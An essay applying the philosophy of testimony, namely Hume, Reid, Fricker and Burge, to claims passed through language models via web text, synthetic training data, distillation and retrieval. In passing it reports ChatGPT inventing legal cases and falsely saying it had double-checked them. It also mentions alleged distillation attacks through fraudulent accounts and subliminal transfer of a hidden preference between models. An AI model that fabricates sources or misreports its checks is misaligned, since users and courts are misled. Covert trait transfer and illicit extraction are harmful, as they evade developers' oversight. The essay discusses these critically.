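# Chains of secondhand testimony when AI models learn from model-generated text

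## What a testimony chain is and how models come to learn from other models

Most of what anyone knows about history, science or last night's match comes from other people's reports. Philosophers call such reports testimony, and the epistemology of testimony is the study of when a hearer is justified in believing them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts as testimony any case in which one person tells another something, in or out of court. Since late 2022, a good deal of testimony has passed through language models, programs that produce text by predicting which word comes next. These models learn from text, some of which other models generated. A claim may therefore go through several models before a person reads it, and philosophers have only begun to ask what would justify believing such a claim.

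Suppose a woman who lives beside a river sees the flood wall give way a little after four in the morning and tells a local reporter. The newspaper prints the time and attributes it to her. A company trains a language model on text that includes the article. Later, the owner of a tourism site asks that model for a page on the town's history. The page says the wall collapsed at 4 a.m. but doesn't mention the woman or the newspaper. A second company includes the page in the training text for its own model. Then a student asks the second model when the wall failed, reads "around 4 a.m." and believes it.

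This is a testimony chain, a series of reports in which each speaker relies on the one before. At each link, a speaker reports something to a hearer, so the reporter is first the woman's hearer and then a speaker to the newspaper's readers. Whether a model can be a speaker in the full sense is disputed, but the word is convenient for the models in the chain too. If the student's belief is true, it is true because of what the woman saw from her window. The student has never heard of her, and nothing in the answer would let the student trace it back to her.

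Suppose the student now learns that the power was out that night and the woman's clock had stopped. This is a defeater, a reason that removes the justification for believing a report. A defeater can itself be defeated. If the woman read the time off her phone, the stopped clock no longer matters. The reporter could ask her how she knew the time, but the student can't. If the newspaper later printed a correction, it may not have reached any of the later links in the chain.

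Philosophers have disagreed about what a hearer needs before believing a report since David Hume and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century. Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the report reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on more testimony. On this view, the student needs something like a record of the model's past answers turning out right. Anti-reductionists, who follow Reid, hold that testimony is a basic source of justification, like sight and memory, so a hearer may believe a report unless there is a reason against it. On this view, the student may accept the time of the collapse until something counts against it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes them, both camps agree that a hearer should not believe a report while a defeater, or reason against it, still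 stands. They disagree about whether a student that has no defeater but has checked nothing may believe the report.

### How a language model takes in text

Training text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these, in the standard formulation that Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, give:

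p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and so on. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts to make the text in the collection more probable. If the newspaper has "4 a.m." and the model gave "4" a low probability, an algorithm calculates the small change to each weight that would have made "4" more likely, and applies it. After training on trillions of tokens, the model tends to continue a sentence about the flood wall the way its training text did.

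No step in this procedure records where anything came from, and in a large training run the documents blend thoroughly. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights that learned from 17 trillion tokens. Early in the run, each update to the weights drew on 12,288 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 100 million tokens. An 800-token article makes up less than a hundred-thousandth of that. The adjustment it contributes is added to those from all the other text, and only the total changes the weights.

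The weights also could not hold the documents themselves. *It's All Training* (2026) cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues (2025) that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, 400 billion weights hold about 180 gigabytes, while 17 trillion tokens of English take up roughly 80 terabytes, several hundred times as much. The estimate comes from models trained on random strings, so it is at best a rough guide for a model of this size and design. The developer may keep the whole collection on disk, and the model may learn a phrase such as "a resident said" as a pattern of words, but the finished model normally has no record linking a claim to the document it came from.

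### Model-written pages in web collections

A claim can pass from one model to another through web collections that happen to contain model-generated pages, through text that developers have models write for training, or through pages that a model retrieves while answering. The tourism page took the first route. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has archived the public web since 2008 and takes a new snapshot roughly once a month. Developers filter these snapshots to make training sets. The share of the web that models have written depends a good deal on whether one counts new pages or all pages.

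There are two main estimates of how much AI text appears on new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025. They took the oldest saved copy of each page and ran its longest paragraph through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI writing. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The study covers only English and relies on one paragraph per page and a single detector.

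Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports a higher figure for a narrower class of page. Graphite, a marketing firm, sampled 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from Common Crawl with publication dates up to March 2026, and averaged the results of three detectors. The share that was mainly AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and about half in early 2025, where it has stayed. Each detector wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before the launch. The check for missed AI articles is weaker, because Graphite tested only unedited model output and not drafts that a person had reworked. Companies also mass-produce articles to attract search traffic, so the figure probably overstates the AI-generated share of new pages in general.

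In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages from July 2026. Old pages lower that share. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, it was 35%, which agrees with Dolezal and colleagues. The agreement is weaker support than it appears because, by the Pew Research Center's account of the method, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset.

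The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), estimated a far higher total. It analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, from 2019 to August 2026, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. The study measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, nearly all of which people must have written, and misses on collections of text already known to be AI-written. After the correction, about 24% of all pages in August 2026, and 32.8% of English-only pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

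Two studies of the same archive, a month apart and with the same main detector, estimated the AI share of the English-language web at 10% and 33%. Missed AI text explains only part of the gap. In the tests that Visokay and colleagues used, the detector caught about 73% of fully AI-generated English text, and dividing 10% by 0.73 gives 14%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how strictly each team set the detector. The Pew setting flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while the other flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. A looser setting also catches more text that a model has only touched up. The larger study is less reliable outside English, where the detector caught just 36% of AI text in tests, so most of the estimate comes from the correction. Together, the four studies suggest that models wrote or edited somewhere between a tenth and a third of English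 pages, and between a third and a half of new ones. These shares are well below the 90% by 2026 that Europol, the European Union's police agency, projected in 2022, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

Graphite found that the share of new articles written by models has plateaued, while Visokay and colleagues found that the total share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before. These findings can both be right. If models write half of new articles but helped write only a quarter of existing pages, each month's additions raise the total share even when the share of new articles stays the same.

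How much AI text ends up in a given model also depends on how developers filter their data. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, compared with 11.6% of pages from the most central sites and about 6% of pages at .gov and .edu addresses. A developer who favours well-connected or official sites will therefore take in less of it.

Detectors also respond only to wording, so none can show where a claim came from. If a reporter has a model tidy up her grammar, her page may be counted as AI text even though she is still the one making the report. A person who repeats a chatbot's answer in his own words adds a model to the chain, but his page will look human. AI wording also doesn't make a page false. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and the rate of factual errors, although 33 monthly samples are weak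 evidence that no link exists.

### Text that models write for training

Developers also have models write training text on purpose, partly because the supply of usable web pages is limited. This text is called synthetic data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) addresses the limited supply and introduces FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens that a model produced by rephrasing web text.

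Trinity Large, the 400-billion-weight model mentioned above, shows how extensive this practice has become. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the Trinity project. About 6.5 trillion were rephrased web pages, another trillion were in languages other than English, and about 800 billion were code. Trinity Large's full training mix was 20 trillion tokens, so synthetic text made up about two fifths of it if all of that text was used. The generating models rewrote selected pages as questions and answers, in a more instructive tone, or in a denser form. If the newspaper's article had been among those pages, the flood might have appeared in the new model's training data only as a quiz question with the answer "4 a.m." This rewriting adds a link to the chain, and at this volume, probably no one read the results.

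*It's All Training* documents a case almost from end to end. The starting point was some 58,000 Wikipedia articles, which are already summaries of other people's publications. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, supplied worked examples, and a team from the company PleIAs and several universities used them to train two smaller helper models, one to write questions and one to answer them. The helpers then went through the articles, with each passage serving as the seed for a hundred variations, and produced nearly 80 billion tokens. New models learned from the resulting corpus, called SYNTH. Three generations of model stand in that line. The facts took a shorter path, because the answering helper had the Wikipedia passage in its input as it wrote. What it got from the frontier model was mainly a way of answering. Counting the models in a chain can thus overstate how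 many times a claim has changed hands. (Repeated training on model output also carries a risk of model collapse, the loss of rare content and then of accuracy over generations.)

The helpers are trained by distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic also accuses three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission, through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September 2026 OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. These allegations come from rivals with a commercial interest. If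 they are correct, people who consult one company's model sometimes receive information that came from another company's model, and nothing in the answer indicates this.

Distillation can also transfer things that the data doesn't state. Xie and Hu describe experiments on subliminal learning, in which researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it generate data unrelated to owls, and trained a student model on that data. The student showed the same preference, even when the researchers had filtered the data, but only if the teacher and student had started as the same model. It is hard to call this transfer testimony, because the data contains no claims about owls.

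### Pages that a model retrieves while answering

The remaining route involves no training, so the model's weights don't change. Many chat systems search the web before they answer. Software fetches pages and places passages from them in the model's input, next to the user's question, and the model predicts an answer from the combined text. Each passage remains separate and has a known address, so the system can print a link beside the claim. The reader can open the page, see who published it and look for a correction. The system has no address to print for a claim learned in training, because training added the article's contribution to those of millions of other tokens.

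One part of the SYNTH corpus trains a model to answer questions from its weights alone. Another part provides the same stream of questions with up to ten retrieved passages and trains the model to cite the ones it uses. The same model can therefore output the same fact with or without a source, depending on how the system around it is set up.

A link shows only the most recent step, however. If the second model had retrieved the tourism page, the student could have visited it, but the sentence there names neither the woman nor the newspaper. It is uncertain how often retrieved pages are themselves written by models. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, research by Graphite found that humans wrote 82% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity. That would mean models wrote nearly one in five, well below their share of new articles, but the figure is secondhand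 and Graphite sells advice on how to appear in search results.

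## The reductionist view: trust needs independent evidence

A reductionist would ask the student what, apart from the answer on the screen, supports the belief that the flood wall failed around 4 a.m. Hume made the classic case for asking this in *Of Miracles*, the tenth section of the *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He starts from the principle that nobody can deduce one event from another by reasoning alone. People know that fire consumes wood because they have always seen it do so. Likewise, only experience links a witness's words to the event they describe. People believe witnesses because, in Hume's words, "we are accustomed to find a conformity between" what witnesses say and what happened.

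Experience also shows why reports usually match the facts. Most people have fairly good memories, tend to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught lying. Hume thinks people would have no reason to believe reports if they had not observed these traits.

Since trust rests on past experience, it should be stronger when that experience is more consistent. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave a person in doubt, while a hundred against one justify a good deal of confidence. Hume says trust should fall when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have a stake in the matter, hesitate, or insist too forcefully. The rarer the reported event, the more past experience counts against the report. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. The prince was wrong but, according to Hume, reasoned correctly from what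 he had seen.

Modern reductionists have turned this into a principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Positive Reasons. It holds that a hearer is justified in believing a report if and only if (a) they have independent reasons to trust it and (b) no reason to doubt it (a "defeater") is left unanswered. Philosophers dispute only (a).

Reductionists hold (a) mainly because they worry about gullibility. Without (a), a reader could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website simply because nothing counted against the post. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, someone sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which says that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to disbelieve it, but also has no idea whether aliens tell the truth, or even whether they use English words in the usual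 way. Reductionists think it would be irrational to believe the notebook.

### Trusting people in general or one speaker at a time

Global reductionists hold that a hearer needs reasons to think testimony in general is reliable. A newspaper reader might reason that the wall probably fell at four because the woman said so and most of what people say is true. Local reductionists hold that the hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this subject and on this occasion. The reporter had such reasons, because the woman lived beside the river, could see the wall from her window and had nothing to gain by lying about the time.

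Elizabeth Fricker, the best-known local reductionist, attacks the idea that hearers have a presumptive right to trust speakers in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She points out that such a right would make "Someone told me so" a complete justification for a belief. She argues that hearers can in fact get independent confirmation that a speaker is trustworthy, and then rejects the positive arguments for a presumptive right. A related chapter, *Epistemic trust in oneself and others*, takes up Richard Foley's argument that anyone who trusts their own faculties is committed to trusting other people's, and replies that only observation can establish whom to trust, and when.

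For Fricker, trustworthiness consists of sincerity and competence. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026), a master's thesis that applies this account to AI, defines both terms. A speaker is sincere if she believes what she knowingly asserts. She is competent about a claim P if P would be true were she to assert it sincerely. If she asserts P and meets both conditions, then P is true. Accepting that a speaker is trustworthy on some occasion therefore means accepting that her report is true, which explains why Fricker won't let a hearer assume trustworthiness.

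The hearer judges whether the speaker is sincere and competent by looking for the best explanation of why she said what she did. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, she may be joking, deluded or right. The hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and competent.

### Circular checks, lack of time and strangers

The philosopher C.A.J. Coady argued in 1992 that global reductionists can't get the evidence they ask for. Suppose someone wants to know whether people generally tell the truth. To check what Alice said, they ask Bill. To check Bill, they ask Carly, and to check Carly they must either go back to Alice, which is circular, or find a fourth person, who also needs checking. Coady added that no one has the time or resources to confirm more than a small fraction of what they have heard about history, medicine or biology. If global reductionism is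 true, people are hardly ever justified in believing what others tell them.

Local reductionists avoid much of this. A person can check a friend's claim to have bought a puppy by going to see it, and after enough such checks has a track record for that friend that doesn't depend on Alice or Bill. Local reductionists also think testimony shouldn't all be lumped together, since people are more reliable about their own taste in music than about politics.

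But local reductionism seems too strict about strangers. A traveller in an unfamiliar country asks a passer-by for directions and hears that the hotel is three blocks down the road. Most people would say the traveller may believe this, despite knowing next to nothing about the speaker. Tim Kenyon's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, is that the hearer can use other information from the context. The traveller might notice, for instance, that the passer-by answered without hesitation and was carrying groceries, as a local would. (Small children, who have almost no evidence about their parents' reliability, are a harder case, and Fricker later exempted them.)

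A more serious problem for Fricker is psychological research showing that people are poor at spotting lies. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) concludes from this research that monitoring speakers for signs of untrustworthiness works no better than blind trust. Michaelian accepts Fricker's argument that hearers need independent reasons but denies that monitoring supplies them. The conclusion is only moderately pessimistic, because people outside the laboratory discover lies by other methods. If so, reductionists should put less weight on a speaker's manner and more on evidence that someone can check afterwards.

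### A person reading a model's answer

The student has even less to go on than the traveller. DuVall points out that the cues Fricker has in mind include how a speaker looks and sounds, which a chat window doesn't show. A hearer can consider what a friend would gain by lying, but a model has no obvious reason to lie or to be honest. A person who sometimes says "I don't know" is also more believable when they do answer. DuVall argues that models always reply, though current ones sometimes decline. The company behind the model has a financial motive, and Hume lists a stake in the matter as a warning sign.

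Fricker denies that a model's output is testimony, and in *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023) calls it a mimicry of communication. Hume's version of reductionism extends to models more easily than hers because it bases trust on an observed match between reports and facts. A model's output can match the facts whether or not the model believes anything.

The chat window can mislead users. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, describes how chatbots take time to reply, call themselves "I" and handle follow-up questions, which encourages people to treat them as human-like and trust them more. Users should match their trust to the model's trustworthiness, but few know what text it learned from or how it works.

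P.D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, examined five ways in which people commonly judge claims they find online, and argued that none works well on chatbots:

- **Authority.** People believe established sources. Magnus denies that a chatbot could be one, because it has a model of how people talk and no independent connection to what they talk about. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT answered that it had double-checked, although it had no access to the legal databases.
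- **Style.** Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics along the way. A model trained on physicists' prose can reproduce the style whether or not the content is right.
- **Plausible content.** A reader can reject an absurd answer. Accepting a plausible one makes sense only if the source is asserting it and not guessing, and chatbot text doesn't reliably mark the difference.
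- **Calibration.** A reader tests a source on familiar matters and then trusts it on unfamiliar ones. With a human expert this works, because it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. But ChatGPT gave good answers about the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then terrible ones about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea under a name that only a handful of papers use.
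- **Sampling.** A reader consults several sources and believes what they share. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots is little better than asking one.

Magnus's examples date from 2023, and the argument about authority is now the weakest, since many chat systems can look things up and link to what they find. The points about style and calibration still apply better, because even a very accurate model writes its mistakes in the same prose as its correct answers. The flood example is closer to the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis than to inductive risk. If only a newspaper and a tourism page ever mentioned the time of this flood, the model's good answers about famous floods are little evidence that it is right about this one.

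### Measured track records

Magnus concludes that people should not trust chatbots without a reason they can explain clearly. A reductionist can answer that a measured track record would be such a reason. DuVall doubts that models can be credible as ordinary testifiers, but accepts that a model can have marks of a credible expert within a particular field, including a track record.

In some fields nobody needs the record. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with formal verification, meaning that a computer checked every step. A reader can accept a theorem because of that check, whatever they think of the AI that helped find it, but no program can check when a flood wall fell.

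For claims like that, a reader has to check a large sample of the model's answers. Someone who checks 30 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 randomly chosen answers, all correct. Most people will never check that many, so they depend on organised tests.

*Humanity's First Exam* tests whether models are reliable on easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Google researchers wrote its 544 questions in May and June 2026, in groups of four close variants. They built each group around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They then tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 85.8% when a model had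 to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

Part of that drop follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with each try independent, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The single-try figure is the relevant one for a person who asks a question once. The consistent score matters more to someone who saw the model answer a question correctly yesterday and assumes it will answer a reworded version correctly today.

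The student can learn little about the flood from either figure. The researchers picked questions that models tend to fail, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and the exam tests elementary skills rather than recall of local history.

A reader might also look for signs that a particular answer is unreliable. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) compared several such signs with the share of models that got each problem wrong. The uncertainty in a model's word-by-word probabilities tracked difficulty less well than the length of the solution or whether the answer changed when the researchers altered the question. The student could therefore ask again in different words and see whether the time changes. But an answer may stay the same only because the same mistake was common in the training text.

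### Track records along a chain

A track record has one great advantage in a chain, which is that no one needs to vet every link. Suppose the student had tested the second model on hundreds of questions about local history and found 95% of the answers correct. That figure would already include the mistakes of witnesses, newspapers, earlier models and tourism sites, because all of them affect the final answer. The student could rely on it without knowing how many links there were. (Hume considered elsewhere whether a long chain of copies wears a claim's support away.)

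However, the record has to belong to the model that gives the answer. Magnus writes that if ChatGPT is reliable to some degree, we can't infer anything about Gemini. A record also doesn't safely carry over from one version of a chatbot to the next, because when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, outsiders can't tell whether it has improved in general or the company has fixed that one answer. DuVall is more hopeful, and suggests that other models' past success with a kind of question can give a user inductive reason to trust a new one.

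That inference has some force because many models learn from similar text, but it is weak without details. Kelly and colleagues report consistent scores ranging from 18.6% to 92.4% among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the flood case, an excellent record for the first model would show that the tourism page was probably accurate, but not that the second model had learned the page correctly.

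An overall record also mixes claims with very different histories. The 95% might combine near-perfect answers about events that hundreds of books describe with much poorer ones about events that appear on a single web page. A local reductionist would want the accuracy rate for claims like the one about the flood wall, but the student can't tell which rate applies because they can't see where the answer came from. If the system had retrieved a page and linked to it, the publisher's name would have given the student at least some of the contextual information that Kenyon relies on.

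The check can also go wrong. The student searches the web, finds "4 a.m." on the tourism page and marks the answer correct. But the second model learned the time from that page, so the match shows only that it reproduced its source. Or the student finds the time on a blog where someone posted the second model's answer, and so checks the model against its own earlier output. This is a smaller version of Coady's circle, as if Alice had vouched for herself. How often this happens is uncertain, but models have written or edited enough of the web to make it a realistic danger.

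Such checks overstate a model's accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time and half its mistakes also appear on model-written pages, a checker who accepts any matching page will pass all the correct answers and half the wrong ones, and will put the model's accuracy at 90%.

Professional tests are less exposed to this, but few meet the strict wording of the positive-reasons principle. The answer key for a history test comes from books and archives, which are testimony too. The coffee-mug question comes closer to meeting the principle because anyone can look at the picture and count, but that also means nobody needs a witness to answer it. Most people know the exam's results only because Google's researchers reported them, and Google makes some of the models. The researchers have published about a fifth of the questions, so a sceptic with access to the models can repeat part of the test.

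A reductionist can use testimony to check a claim, as long as the support for that testimony eventually ends in something that someone observed. The student therefore has to look beyond the web pages. The newspaper's print archive would show what the woman said. A river gauge that recorded the water dropping suddenly just after four would be better evidence, because its reading would not depend on her, the newspaper or either model.

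## The anti-reductionist view: trust by default until there is reason to doubt

People rarely check records or measurements before believing what they hear, and anti-reductionists think such checks are rarely necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their principle Presumptive Right. Under this principle, a hearer may justifiably believe a speaker unless there is an unanswered reason, called a defeater, to think the report is false or unlikely to be true.

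Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, defended this view in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He held that people are born with a tendency to tell the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them, which he called the principle of credulity. If most speakers are honest and know what they are talking about, a hearer who believes them by default will usually be right. People also have some sense of when not to trust a speaker, which limits their credulity.

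Reid's evidence came from children. If people learned to trust from experience, as Hume thought, their trust would grow as their experience did. Reid observed the opposite, that credulity is "strongest in childhood, and limited and restrained by experience". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a modern version from Alvin Plantinga, in which a five-year-old hears from his father that Australia is a large country. The child doesn't reason that his father has usually been right before, and he couldn't have reasoned that way about the first things anyone told him. James Van Cleve is among the reductionists who accept that small children's trust is not justified in the sense that matters for knowledge, though he holds that it is useful to them.

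Reid also compared testimony with perception. Someone who sees a cup on the table may believe it is there without first proving that their eyes work, which they could hardly do without using their eyes. Anti-reductionists think hearers may likewise believe what they are told without first proving that the speaker is reliable. Reid also saw a difference, since hearers rely on a speaker's authority and perception involves no such reliance on the object seen. Paul Faulkner has turned this difference into an objection, because speakers, unlike cups, can lie. Christopher Green replies that people can also plant fake objects, yet nobody concludes that seeing always needs independent support. Peter Graham adds that if free choice made speakers too unpredictable for default trust, it would also make their track records, which reductionists rely on, a poor guide.

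A language model has no obvious motive to lie, so Faulkner's objection has less force here. Reid's reason for trusting speakers is also weaker, because it rests on a human tendency to tell the truth. A model learns to produce probable text, and how often that text is true depends on what the model learned from and how its developers trained it afterwards.

### Burge's argument from intelligible speech

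Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, looked for a basis for default trust that would not depend on human nature. In "Content Preservation" (1993) he defended what he called the Acceptance Principle: a person is entitled to accept something intelligible that is presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. An entitlement, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains, is a right to believe that holds even if the believer could not say what gives it. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, condenses the argument to this:

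1. An intelligible message is a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth.
3. So an intelligible message is a sign of truth.

Burge supports the link between intelligibility and rationality by arguing that a source can say something meaningful only if it has beliefs and intentions and uses reasons in forming them. A rational source, he continues, perceives, remembers and reasons, and in normal conditions these abilities produce mostly true beliefs and correct many of the false ones. Other things being equal, then, what such a source presents as true will be true. The argument doesn't depend on the source being human, and Graham remarks that it would apply just as well to a Martian or an intelligent blob.

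An obvious objection is that rational people sometimes lie. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests. A liar may be acting sensibly but still goes against that function, so a hearer is entitled to presume that a speaker is sincere until something suggests otherwise.

Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that Burge has shown it to hold by reason alone. A thing can have a function it rarely fulfils, as with sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs though very few do. So even if presenting the truth is a function of reason, rational speakers may not usually present it. Much of what people report also comes from perception, and by 2003 Burge no longer held that perception must be reliable in normal conditions. Graham's doubts leave open the possibility that testimony is reliable only because of facts about human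 social life. If so, the principle gives no assurance about text produced in some other way.

Burge later withdrew a bolder claim, that a hearer's warrant for believing testimony can be wholly independent of the senses. A hearer has to see or hear the words, and Burge came to think this perception always contributes to the warrant. He still held that accepting testimony is not an inference from evidence about the speaker.

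### Whether the entitlement extends to machines

In 1998 Burge discussed a case in which the report comes from a computer. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had announced a proof of the four colour theorem, which holds that four colours are always enough to colour a map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a supercomputer took more than a month to check. Nobody could go through the result by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that belief in the theorem rested on the empirical premise that carefully written programs are reliable.

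Duede and Davey explain in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* why Burge disagreed. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember having proved a step they need, and carry on without testing that memory. Burge thought memory was a resource for reasoning, and that people may rely on such resources unless something suggests a fault. He thought Appel and Haken's computer was another such resource, because it carried out their own reasoning faster than they could. In his view, they were entitled to believe its print-outs unless they learned that the machine had malfunctioned.

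Burge does not extend this to every device. Trusting a thermometer goes beyond reasoning, so it needs empirical support. He also considers a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Listeners don't share the genius's reasoning, so they lack the kind of warrant Appel and Haken had, though the genius's good track record could give them inductive grounds for belief.

Duede and Davey group language models with the genius. Appel and Haken could say in principle what their program was doing at any moment, such as checking case 734 for a four-colouring. Engineers understand how a language model is trained, but they generally can't state the rules by which the trained model gets from a question to an answer. The model's unsupported answers can give at most inductively justified belief.

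Duede and Davey are writing about mathematics. A hearer doesn't normally need to know how a speaker's mind works, so the reporter could believe the woman by the river even if she were as opaque as the genius. In Burge's scheme, her opacity is excused because she is a rational source. A model could therefore qualify either as an instrument whose reasoning its users understand or as a rational speaker. Current models aren't transparent instruments, and whether any of them is a rational speaker is disputed.

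### The alien notebook and the duty to stay alert

Reductionists use the anonymous blogger and Lackey's alien notebook to argue that default trust permits gullibility. Some anti-reductionists disagree about the notebook, and say that refusing to believe a plain report without grounds for suspicion is also a fault. Green compares the notebook's finder to someone who suddenly finds themselves in a strange place and sees objects through what looks like a window, but could be a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. Green argues that if this person may believe what they see, the finder may believe the notebook.

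The parallel is not decisive, because a cautious person might hesitate at the window as well. A more promising reply is that these readers do have reason for doubt. Any adult who uses the internet knows that anonymous posts are often wrong, and finding English prose in an alien's notebook is strange enough to make anyone wonder what it means. The drawback is that this reply relies heavily on background knowledge, and default trust alone will seldom settle the matter for an experienced adult.

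Laurence BonJour's work on clairvoyance suggests a deeper objection. If evidence that a source is unreliable destroys justification, why doesn't a complete lack of evidence that it is reliable do the same? Green answers with fraud law. People who sue for fraud lose if they had reason to disbelieve the lie, but they don't lose merely because they never checked whether the liar was honest.

Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson add to default trust the condition that hearers must stay alert enough to notice any reason for doubt. This condition excludes careless readers of blogs, and it brings the view close to Fricker's demand that hearers monitor speakers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether the two views still differ in much more than name.

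Alertness helps only if warning signs reach the hearer. A witness who is unsure may look nervous, but a model's false answer may show no sign of being wrong, as the lawyers who cited ChatGPT's invented cases discovered. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training preserves general patterns in how people write more consistently than it preserves who said something, where it came from or what counted against it. In the flood example, the newspaper's later correction is the kind of information that would be lost. The student could then be as watchful as Goldberg and Henderson ask and still see no warning sign.

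Goldberg's account of children suggests a way around this. He argues that a small child can gain knowledge from testimony partly because parents monitor it on the child's behalf and keep bad testimony away. AI developers do something similar when they filter training text. But they mostly filter whole pages by quality, and a filter that favours good writing would let through a well-written page with the wrong time on it.

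### Fluent text and the links of a chain

When Burge published his argument in 1993, connected prose nearly always had a human author who meant it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this is no longer true. It describes a model as producing text that fits the context, without the processes by which people form, test and revise beliefs. If that is right, fluency alone is no longer a sign that the immediate source is rational.

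A defender of Burge could reply that the model's words still come from rational sources, since people wrote most of what it learned from. In the flood example, even the particular claim has such a source, because "4 a.m." goes back to a woman who saw the wall give way. But a model can also combine a flood from one document with a time from another, producing an equally intelligible claim that nobody ever reported. Although intelligible text still shows that rational beings were involved somewhere in its history, it no longer shows that any of them believed the claim.

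A chain also raises the question of whether default trust can pass through a link that had no entitlement of its own. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, shows that Burge's view gives different answers for entitlement and for knowledge. The hearer's default entitlement arises afresh with each report and comes from the hearer's own ability to understand and accept speech, not from the speaker. If the Acceptance Principle covers models' answers at all, the student can have this entitlement even if the second model has no beliefs and so was never entitled to anything.

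Knowledge depends on the rest of the chain. Burge compares testimony here to the kind of memory that holds a conclusion in place without adding to its support. If the woman saw the wall fall and each link kept her report intact, her seeing it helps to explain how the student knows. If nobody in the chain had good grounds, the student may be reasonable, and even right, but doesn't know. (Whether each speaker must also know the claim is a separate dispute.)

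Long chains are awkward for the anti-reductionist view, because a hearer at the tenth link has the same default right to believe a report as a hearer at the first, however much could have gone wrong in between. An anti-reductionist can say that the tenth hearer does nothing wrong by believing it, but the default right doesn't help that hearer tell a faithfully transmitted report from a garbled one.

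### Whether widespread model text defeats default trust

On Burge's view, people who leave normal conditions without noticing keep their entitlement to believe what they are told. Someone who moves to a town full of practised liars may believe the neighbours until there is some sign of the lying. Likewise, readers who don't know that models write web pages may believe what they read there. But most readers now do know, and they usually can't tell which pages models wrote. They therefore have a standing reason to suspect that conditions are not normal. One could argue from this that they no longer have a default right to believe an unsigned web page.

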